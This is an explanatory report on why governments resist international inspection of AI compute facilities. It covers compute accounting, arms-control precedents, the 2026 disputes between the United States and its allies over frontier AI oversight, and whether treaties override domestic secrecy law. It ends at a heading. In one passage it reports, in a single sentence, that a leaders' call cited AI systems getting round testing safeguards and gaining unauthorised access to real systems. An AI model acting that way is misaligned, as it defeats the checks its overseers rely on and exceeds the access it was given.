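# National-security objections to international inspection of AI compute facilities, and how allies dispute whether treaties override them

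## What inspectors would see in a compute facility, and why governments object

Researchers and policy analysts have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, partly modeled on the treaties that limit nuclear tests and chemical weapons. Each party to such an agreement would want to check that the others were complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because that much hardware gives a verifier something physical to inspect. Many proposals therefore start with the buildings that house the chips, and several would send foreign or international inspectors inside. Some of those buildings may also hold work that the host state (the state where the site stands, whoever owns it) keeps secret. As of October 2026,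 no treaty on compute inspection is in force and the schemes for AI are only proposals, so most of the evidence on how governments treat inspectors comes from older arms control.

A compute facility is a data centre with enough AI chips to train or run advanced AI models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide and think only a small fraction house AI chips such as Nvidia's H100. However, developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so a state that wanted to cheat could split a forbidden training run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too, which would increase the number of places where they could come across secrets.

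### What an inspector would ask for

These schemes rely mainly on compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm it, and the operator then argues that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours over thirty days. If inspectors can confirm jobs that used 7 million, the parties can argue about whether the remaining 200,000 are enough for a violation.

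To verify the number of chips in a facility, inspectors would compare a random sample of those on the racks with a registry and use cameras to detect chips leaving the building. The chip count determines the facility's total computing power, so a rival could use it to work out how much the state could turn to military use in a crisis. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, identifies location and computing capacity as basic facts that can reveal strategically sensitive information.

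How the chips are connected matters because training a large model requires many chips to exchange a lot of data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything outside. Such a group can answer users' text queries but cannot efficiently join a large training run. An inspector who traces the cables can tell whether a hall is built that way. The inspector can also see where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises what an article in the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks calls its most valuable industrial process.

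Inspectors can check the register against power use and utilisation (the share of the chips' capacity in use at a given moment). An idle chip draws little current, so if a hall ran at full power for six weeks while the register showed light use, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy. The readings don't show what the chips were computing, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell one workload from another by power draw if a state were trying to mislead inspectors. Over months, though, the readings could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is.

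Network traffic and logs reveal more about the work a facility is doing. Baker and colleagues describe a tap, a device vetted by both sides that intercepts data passing between chips so that a verifier can look for departures from the declared use. Logs record which jobs ran and when. Either could expose an undeclared training run, but could also show which facilities serve military or intelligence customers. A tap without tight restrictions could also copy parts of the model.

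The workload would reveal the most to inspectors. If the operator hands over the code, data and model for a declared job, a verifier can rerun part of it and check whether the results match. But a thief would want those same files. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the rerun in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they admit would be difficult.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, combines most of these measures: in-person inspections, declared workloads, re-runs, and limits on the bandwidth between chips. According to its commentary, monitoring only from the perimeter, by heat, power draw and network bandwidth, would yield clues but probably not reasonable assurance. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion for a different reason: many of the discreet technical methods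 need years of development, and physical access can often replace them. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely on the most intrusive tools.

The measurements also reveal more when combined with other information. War on the Rocks gives the example of combining a narrow compliance report with satellite images, hiring data and supply-chain movements to get evidence of when a laboratory will finish its next model. A rival can also store the measurements and analyze them with future systems, so a state that admits inspectors has to account for disclosures whose extent it cannot yet know.

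### Secret and commercial work in one building

Frontier AI is already used in classified programmes, government work whose details domestic law forbids disclosing to people without clearance. In June 2025 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national-security agencies, and said that only users in classified environments had access to them. Outsiders usually know much less about which buildings host such work. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data-centre facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. This claim by a belligerent does not establish that any classified AI ran there, but it illustrates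 how an adversary may treat a commercial building as a military one.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call secrets "colocated" when they sit beside the thing an inspector has come to check. War on the Rocks illustrates the problem with a comparison from work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents inside a plant full of unrelated trade secrets. A big AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it has many uses, and it may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes in turn.

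The objection is stronger when a facility mixes commercial and classified work, because inspectors need to account for all of its chips. Limiting them to the commercial part would leave a gap. If 2,000 of the 10,000 chips were off limits, about 1.4 million chip-hours a month would drop out of the calculation, and a state that meant to cheat would do it there. The exclusion would also reveal roughly how large the secret programme is. The host state therefore cannot shield the classified work completely without undermining the check on the rest of the facility.

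### Four objections that go under one name

An official who refuses an inspector on national-security grounds may have any of at least four objections in mind, and a good answer to one can leave the others unresolved.

Inspections can expose secrets even when everyone acts in good faith. An honest inspector who counts chips to verify a limit still records the number in a report. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that any scheme should separate evidence of compliance from everything else the equipment picks up, and should let the inspected state confirm what left the building. The article concedes that nobody knows whether these safeguards would hold against a determined state.

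The suspicion that inspection is a cover for spying concerns the inspectors and whoever sent them. Coe and Vaynman note that an inspection team may include spies who recruit sources or identify targets for a strike, and they write that the Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated inspection teams in Iraq before the 2003 war. Stricter vetting of inspectors helps address this suspicion but does not reduce what the inspection itself reveals.

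Governments also object that inspections would expose a site's vulnerabilities. Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, and a walk through the plant would show where these are. This objection seems weaker than it sounds for physical attacks, because large data centres are hard to conceal and the Iranian drones reached their targets without any treaty inspection. The risk of cyberattack is harder to dismiss, because a monitoring device that a foreign government helped to design would sit on some of the most sensitive cables in the building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that several countries would have to audit such equipment before anyone could trust it to contain no hidden back door.

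A government may also cite national security to protect commercial secrets, such as training methods that a company doesn't want a competitor to learn. War on the Rocks lists commercial confidentiality among the disputes that caused the negotiations on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention to fail. Commercial and security secrets are unusually hard to separate in AI, since Brookings counts model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) as both intellectual property and a strategic national capability. As a rough test, the security claim looks weak if the company already shows the same information to foreign customers or investors.

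### Why access that reassures one side exposes the other

Coe and Vaynman formally model the general problem with two states. The first could arm in secret, while the second watches and may respond by attacking or arming itself. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring. Monitoring makes the second state more likely to catch a violation, but may also improve its prospects in a later conflict, because inspectors see militarily useful things.

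A deal needs a minimum level of openness, at which cheating is likely enough to be discovered that the inspected state does better by complying. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. When spies and satellites alone cannot make discovery likely enough, a deal is possible only if the minimum is no greater than the maximum. Openness exceeds the maximum when the inspecting state's gain from turning on its opened-up rival, plus the rival's gain from ending access and arming, is greater than the total value of peace. No division of the benefits would then keep both states in the deal.

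In the model, if monitoring gave the watcher no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up until cheating became hopeless and lose nothing by it. On this account, agreement fails because the access needed to remove the fear of cheating would harm the inspected state's security, not because of that fear alone. The harm is small where civilian firms run the sites in a country with a free press, and large where a secretive state's military runs them. A mixed compute facility falls somewhere between.

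Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was worried partly about an ally, France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany and would have seen how little Britain had to back it.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off is usually severe, so neither side will accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. How well their model applies to AI is also uncertain. War on the Rocks argues that better analysis increases both what a monitor can detect and what else it can infer. That could lower both the minimum access needed to verify compliance and the maximum access a state will tolerate, and it is unclear which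 would fall faster.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a nuclear test ban show the trade-off. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, records that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often treated anything above three as equivalent to spying.

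Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the earlier American demand for twenty inspections to a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, and report that President Kennedy would later have considered six or even five. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), sent in December 1962, Kennedy offered reasonable precautions against espionage while inspectors travelled to a site. He also granted that a suspicious tremor might coincide with a highly sensitive defence installation, and called this "a real problem". In July 1963 Khrushchev still withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, and the treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

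For both sides, inspection was about more than earthquakes. Burr and Montford find that American officials under President Eisenhower had valued it partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He talked about spies, but exposing this weakness seems to have worried him at least as much. Still, four extra visits a year seem unlikely to have revealed that much more than the first three. The exact number probably owed a good deal to domestic politics, since Kennedy also faced sceptical Joint Chiefs of Staff and a Senate that had to approve any treaty.

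### Kinds of inspection, and who has consented

The visits in dispute in 1963 would have followed a suspicious event, whereas a routine inspection is a planned check of a site that the state has declared. A challenge inspection comes at short notice at the request of another treaty party. It can feel like coercion to the inspected government, but it rests on consent because that government agreed in advance not to refuse. Turning the inspectors away therefore breaks a commitment, unless the treaty allows an exception. In a forced inspection, the victors in a war or the UN Security Council impose the inspection on a state that did not freely agree to it.

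Inspections can also differ in who does the measuring. In a joint inspection, both sides, or two inspectorates, do the work together. In an observer-based inspection, one party does the checking while another watches and draws its own conclusions. Any of these arrangements may include managed access, which is a set of negotiated limits on what inspectors see inside, such as covering equipment or choosing rooms at random.

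The proposals for AI do not always make clear which kind of inspection they intend. The 2025 draft treaty provides for in-person inspections and suggests giving foreigners less physical access at more sensitive facilities. A proposal in War on the Rocks describes a joint secretariat that would request managed access when evidence pointed to a violation. This would come close to a challenge inspection if the host state had promised in advance to grant such requests from another party, but if the host remained free to decline, inspection would be by invitation only.

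## How the United States and its allies divided over AI oversight in 2026

Any scheme for compute inspection must give someone the right to request entry. In the autumn of 2026, governments began to argue publicly about whether an international body should have any role in checking frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. More than twenty leaders, most from states allied with the United States, asked UN members to consider such a body. President Donald Trump rejected international control the next day. In November, a smaller group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that left out the proposed body.

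### The September call

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched their appeal on 21 September. The English text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to consider a new international body that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once AI systems pass certain levels of capability.

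The signatories do not define "verification", and "enable" is vague. An institution could enable verification either by sending its own inspectors or by approving test methods for national authorities to use at home. Støre may have had inspectors in mind. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), he compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) summarised the proposal as a body that would "verify compliance", a larger role than the signatories had described.

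It is also unclear what anyone would verify. Checking a company's safety tests requires access to the model, which an evaluator can often get from another country. Checking a limit on training requires some account of the chips, which would be the inspectors' job. The signatories mention neither chips nor data centres. The appeal isn't binding either. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and create the agency.

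The 22 names on the first list come from 20 countries and include Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries belong to NATO: Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. Australia has its own defence treaty with the United States. The others are Bahrain, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. When the Dutch government published the statement on 22 September, Stanciuc counted 21 countries, so another may have joined overnight.

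Accounts of France's role differ. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes an emerging alliance between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway. It reports that President Emmanuel Macron discussed AI regulation with Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney while France was urging the UN Security Council to take it up. But France is not on the Finnish list, and Stanciuc names it among the absent powers, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. The most likely explanation is that Macron backed the campaign without signing this text, and preferred to organise one of his own.

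Other supporters proposed different institutions. Carney called for a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the UN's work on climate change, and perhaps an institution to set common technical standards, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call and repeated its phrase about verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A standards body might never need to inspect a facility, so support for an institution does not necessarily mean support for inspections.

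### What Trump objected to

Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, which he said his government would now call "super intelligence". *Trump* (2026), published by the conservative American site RedState, quotes this part of the speech at length. In the extract, Trump says that whoever wins in AI "wins", that the United States leads China by a lot, and that he will not stifle something that may be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also says "we have to be careful", but leaves monitoring of the technology to the US Department of Justice and other law-enforcement bodies. Elsewhere in the address, he rejected global government and defended nations' right to remain sovereign, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

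He raised the subject again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen, China. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed to be managed carefully.

In these published extracts, he cites growth, competition and national control as his reasons, and does not mention classified programmes, spies or foreign inspectors. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, argued similarly at the Security Council the day after the UN speech, warning that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

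Trump came closest to a secrecy argument after his September summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Asked about working with China on AI, he told reporters that he would rather not integrate, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". This resembles the fear in Coe and Vaynman's model that a rival will benefit from what it is allowed to see. But Trump was talking about cooperation with a competitor in general, and a government can want to protect a technological lead without having a specific secret to protect at a given facility.

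What a negotiator could offer in reply depends on why Washington objects. If it feared that inspectors would see classified work, the other side could propose managed access or let Americans take the measurements. Neither concession would address Trump's stated objection, which is to the inspecting body itself, and an administration could refuse on those grounds even if it believed the inspection equipment was perfect. Secrecy may well become the official reason if anyone drafts an inspection clause, but Trump's speeches are poor evidence of how his officials would argue that case.

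The dispute also has a precedent in the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign a non-binding declaration that around 60 countries supported, including China, India and Germany. Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan* quotes the British complaint that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain wanted the declaration to deal with security more fully, which is nearly the opposite of the objection to inspectors. The United States objected to excessive regulation and the declaration's multilateral language.

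### The Paris Declaration

Macron convened a remote meeting on 9 November 2026, and this time Britain signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available from the Government of the Netherlands. The leaders of eight other states also signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. So did the heads of nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

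Five of the nine states had also signed the September call; the new signatories were France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Germany, Australia and Spain had signed in September but are missing from the Paris list, which remained open to further signatures. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, according to the Élysée Palace account in cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. His government did not sign, although some of the largest American AI companies accepted the commitments.

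The signatories use the word "verification" once, listing it with transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that urgently need "tangible and immediate results", but never define it. The commitments that follow suggest a modest meaning. Companies are to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, with oversight from those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Developers agree to support outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. Each state would thus oversee companies through its own authorities, and no signatory acquires a right to check another.

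An evaluation of this kind can establish how dangerous a known model is, but it can't rule out that others exist. If a company gives evaluators its newest commercial model but has also trained a more capable version for an intelligence agency, even thorough tests of the first will not reveal the second. To find the second model, someone would have to account for the computing time it used, and the Declaration contains nothing on chips, data centres or access to sites.

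The signatories address secrecy in one place, where they agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository that could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They do not say what makes a finding sensitive or who decides, so the decision would presumably fall to the government or company that holds the finding. Some secrecy is justified, since a report that a model can help make a nerve agent should not include the recipe. But the holder could also withhold a merely embarrassing result as sensitive, and no outsider could tell the difference.

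Little remains of the September proposal for an institution. The signatories cite the call as one of several efforts that laid the groundwork, but offer in its place only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incident reports. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Consensus among such different signatories probably required leaving the institution out. Britain has kept the subject open, with its prime minister, Andy Burnham, saying in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the British presidency of the G20 in 2027.

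### How AI law already exempts security work

The governments that want more international oversight have not offered to open their own secret programmes to it. Eight of the countries on the first September list belong to the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed AI law that binds several states. Article 2(3) of the Act preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body they entrust with the task. It also excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor.

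The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on where it runs. If a company sells one model to both hospitals and an intelligence service, the preamble confirms that the model must comply with the Act, though the intelligence service's own use of it is excluded. If the company builds a separate version solely for the service, that version is entirely outside the Act, even if it runs on an adjacent rack. A European regulator could therefore have full powers over some of the systems in a data hall and none over others.

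The second exclusion refers to AI "systems", so it may not cover general-purpose models, the large models on which developers build many different systems. The Act has separate rules for these models, and a company might train one in secret before anyone had built a system with it. The protection for national-security powers would probably cover a state's own programme, but the wording makes it harder to tell whether a company acting on its own initiative would be exempt.

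The EU AI Act's exclusion widened during the negotiations. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In their common position of December 2022, the member governments added defence and national security. France was among those that wanted a wide exclusion. The European Parliament's 2023 version omitted the national-security exemption, so the Act could have covered intelligence services' software. The final text largely follows the governments' position. The main division was between ministers and parliamentarians. Governments that disagreed about much else in the Act shared an interest in keeping their security services out of it.

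The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This is looser than the EU wording, because an activity can be related to national security without serving it exclusively. The article adds the understanding that such activities will respect international law and democratic institutions, but no inspector checks whether they do. The convention excludes national defence entirely, because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside its remit.

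The sharpest dispute between governments in those talks was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The European Union wanted it to, while American negotiators, supported by some other non-European states, wanted it to bind public authorities and let each party decide about companies. Under the compromise, each party must address the risks from private actors but may choose how. The security exemption seems to have divided governments less, and much of the criticism of it came from civil-society groups that objected to a blanket exclusion. Whether any such clause would override an inspection duty in another treaty depends on the general law of security exceptions.

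Both laws can achieve their purpose despite these exemptions. Safety rules on medical software still protect hospital patients when the army's software is exempt. But a state that wanted to cheat on a limit on computing power would use the exempt chips, so copying either clause into a compute treaty would defeat the treaty's purpose.

### China, the hotline and the question of taking sides

Support for international oversight does not follow alliances. China did not sign the September call, but its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework". That stated position is closer to Norway's and Finland's than to that of the United States. But a framework that requires consensus would let any state block intrusive checks, and The Irish Times' report of Fu's remarks includes no offer to admit inspectors. On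 29 July, China also founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, presents the organization as part of a race for AI dominance beyond China's borders.

The two powers did agree at the September summit to set up a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents. Their economic officials had discussed the idea a few days earlier, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). A hotline is compatible with Trump's objections because each government decides what to report and nobody enters the other's facilities. It could help in an emergency that both want to contain, but it would be of little use for finding a secret training run, which a government would have no reason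 to report. Trump's speech in Shenzhen two months later gave no sign that the hotline had made him more willing to accept international controls.

Fu also accused unnamed powers of "forcing countries to pick sides" in technology. The Irish Times interprets this as criticism of Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for AI and semiconductors less dependent on China. The accusation is weak evidence that Washington has pressed any particular ally, because it comes from the rival that the initiative is meant to exclude. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* reports that von der Leyen, speaking in Paris on 2 December, said both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year. She concluded that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Neither statement shows that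 the United States has told an ally to stay out of an inspection scheme. An ally that relies on American chips might hesitate to join one even without a threat.

The allies still disagree about whether to have an inspecting body at all, and even those who want to explore one have not agreed that it should inspect compute facilities. A dispute over a specific facility could arise in Bahrain, which signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. Iranian state media claimed that an Amazon data centre there supported American military and intelligence work. If an international body asked to enter such a building, the host state might agree while the United States might object. No such dispute had arisen by early December 2026, because no international agreement gave anyone the right to request entry.

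## Whether a treaty overrides domestic secrecy law

Suppose a future treaty gave inspectors a right to enter data centres, and a host state turned them away because its secrecy law bars foreigners from part of the building. Under international law, the refusal would breach the treaty unless the treaty itself contained an exception, even though an official who let the inspectors in might be committing a crime under the host's own law.

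### Domestic law as an excuse

Under international law, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith (Article 26). A party may not cite its internal law to justify a failure to perform (Article 27). Internal law includes secrecy statutes, constitutions and presidential orders on classification.

The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. The rule still binds the United States, because it is older than the Convention and applies to states as custom. The United States benefited from the rule in 1872, when arbitrators ordered Britain to pay for damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate warships built in Britain. Britain had argued that its law gave it too little power to stop the ships, and the arbitrators rejected that defense.

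Article 27 has one exception. Under Article 46, a state may dispute its consent to a treaty if it gave that consent in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who can conclude treaties. A state might have such an argument if its foreign minister joined a compute treaty without a parliamentary vote that the constitution plainly required. A secrecy statute wouldn't support this argument, because it governs what officials may disclose, not who may conclude treaties. Article 46 also concerns consent to the treaty itself, so it would be poorly suited to refusing a single inspection.

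A government that wants to protect its secrets therefore has to act before the treaty binds it. It can negotiate an exception, or it can attach a reservation (a statement that it does not accept part of the treaty) when it joins. But many arms-control treaties forbid reservations, and even where a treaty does not mention them, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's purpose. A reservation exempting every classified data hall from a limit on computing power would probably fail that test.

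### What American officials would have to obey

The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts enforce only those that are self-executing, meaning they operate as domestic law without a further act of Congress. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas*. Police had not told José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, that he could ask his consulate for help, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of fifty other Mexicans.

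The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) held that this ruling did not bind the Texas courts. Judges look at a treaty's wording to decide whether the president who negotiated it and the Senate that approved it meant it to take effect automatically. Brooklyn Law School's *Treaty Research Guide* quotes the majority opinion as saying that treaties "are not domestic law" unless Congress has passed implementing statutes or the treaty itself conveys an intention to take effect automatically. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) explains that none of the three treaties at issue, including the UN Charter, met this test. UN members "undertake" to comply with the international court's decisions, which the majority read as a promise of future political action. President George W. Bush had told the state courts to comply, but the justices held that he could not turn such a treaty into domestic law by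 himself. Texas executed Medellín that August, although nobody in the case disputed that the United States had an international duty to review his conviction.

The wording of a compute treaty would affect whether American courts could apply it without implementing legislation from Congress. If each party "undertakes to provide access", courts would probably wait for that legislation. A clause under which inspectors "may enter, notwithstanding any domestic law" would be more likely to take effect immediately, but the Senate could still declare it non-self-executing as a condition of approval.

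Self-executing treaties and federal statutes have equal rank, and when they conflict the later one prevails. The Supreme Court applied this rule to ship inspections in 1933. Customs law let the Coast Guard board ships within twelve miles of the shore, but a 1924 treaty with Britain allowed it to board British ships only within an hour's sailing of the shore. The Court held that the treaty had narrowed the older power. Similarly, a self-executing compute treaty made in 2028 could override a 1954 secrecy statute, and a 2030 statute could then override the treaty. The 2030 statute would change only American law, so the United States would still owe the other parties access and would breach the treaty by following the statute.

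Courts try to avoid such conflicts by reading treaties and statutes together, and they would probably want clear wording before concluding that a treaty had suspended criminal secrecy law. Most American classification rests on an executive order, which a president can amend or waive for an inspector. Nuclear secrets, however, fall under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. Disclosing it can bring a long prison sentence. The government may share some of this information with other countries, but only on conditions that Congress has set and a president cannot waive. A computing facility that simulated warheads would hold such information, so a president who wanted to admit inspectors might need Congress to change the law. Congress can also include a power to refuse inspections in the law that carries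 out a treaty, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Allied governments have different rules on whether a treaty overrides domestic law. Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that bind everyone prevail over conflicting statutes, whereas in Britain a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament legislates. The same inspection clause could therefore give Dutch and British officials different duties when inspectors arrive, even though both governments would have the same obligations to the other parties.

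### Courts that asked for secrets

International judges have rarely had to rule on a state's refusal to reveal a secret, and their rulings have depended heavily on the powers states had given them. The oldest major ruling, on the Corfu Channel, arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946. Albania argued that the ships had come partly to spy. One British commander had reported studying the coastal defences "with reference to XCU", and the International Court of Justice (1949) asked Britain for the documents those initials referred to. Britain's representative pleaded naval secrecy, and British witnesses declined to answer questions about the documents.

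The judges drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. They noted Britain's statement that the orders dealt only with how to respond to fire from the coast, and held by fourteen votes to two that the passage had not violated Albanian sovereignty. The court had few other options, because Article 49 of its statute lets it call for documents and take "formal note" of a refusal but gives it no power to compel their production.

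Britain lost a different part of the case. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, and a French officer observed the second day. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before someone removed them. The International Court of Justice unanimously found that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that only the most powerful states would in practice be able to use such a right. A government that suspects a hidden training run therefore cannot send its own people to collect proof without consent. Some of the most useful evidence in the case came from an agreed visit in January 1949, when the court's experts went to the coast with experts from both sides and Albanian officials. They tested whether lookouts could see a blacked-out ship at night, and their findings helped persuade the court that Albania must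 have known about the mines.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) took a much firmer position in October 1997. Prosecutors wanted Croatian military documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. Croatia cited the Corfu Channel case and argued that only the state itself can determine its national security needs. The appeals judges disagreed for three reasons. The tribunal's statute required states to comply with its orders, while the statute of the International Court of Justice lacked such mandatory language. The requirement contained no security exception, although the drafters had written limits elsewhere when they wanted them. And a war crimes tribunal could not function if armies could withhold documents showing who gave the orders.

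The judges nevertheless devised a way to protect real secrets. They would consider whether the state had cooperated in good faith. A single judge could read the documents in a closed hearing, with only the state present and no transcript. The state would supply certified translations so that the tribunal's translators would not have to see the text. The judge would return any document that was irrelevant, or whose relevance was outweighed by a legitimate security concern. The judge might also let the state black out parts of the remaining documents if a senior official explained the reasons under oath.

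In exceptional cases, a state could withhold one or two documents that were highly sensitive and barely relevant. The responsible minister would have to swear that he had personally read them, briefly describe their contents, and explain why they mattered little to the trial and why the state wanted to withhold them. If the judge remained unconvinced, the tribunal could formally find the state non-compliant and report the finding to the UN Security Council.

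Croatia won in part, because the ICTY judges quashed the original subpoena and held that they could not address binding orders to state officials acting in their official capacity. The judges also had no means of searching a ministry, so enforcement depended on the Security Council. Their authority came from the Council's power to bind all UN members when it acts against threats to peace, and a treaty inspectorate would not have that authority unless the Council gave it. Still, the judges' reasoning from the lack of a national-security exception could apply to any firmly worded inspection clause. They also doubted laws that Australia and New Zealand had passed to carry out their duties to the tribunal, because those laws let national authorities refuse requests that would harm security.

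Governments chose a more cautious arrangement when they themselves negotiated the Rome treaty of 1998, which created the permanent International Criminal Court. *International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004), an article about the Blaškić decision, contrasts that decision with the treaty's "more protective" provisions. Under them, a state that fears for its security must first try to reach a solution with the court, for example by supplying a summary or an edited document. If that fails, the state can usually keep the material. The judges may then draw inferences from its absence, and in some circumstances may report the state for failing to cooperate.

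The International Court of Justice faced the problem again in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), in which Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which had directed the Yugoslav army. The Yugoslavia tribunal had received them under confidentiality rules that grew out of the Blaškić decision, but the public version was redacted. The court declined to order Serbia to produce the redacted parts. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it.

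According to *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, an article from the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, Bosnia's lawyer, Sakib Softić, said the court believed it already had enough evidence. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, regretted in his dissent how the court had dealt with the blacked-out passages. Outsiders could not tell at the time whether those passages would have changed the result. Bosnia bore the risk that they would have, because it had to prove its accusation. In a dispute over a compute facility, the state that suspected cheating would face the same problem, unless the treaty made the host account for every chip.

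### Clauses that leave the decision to the state

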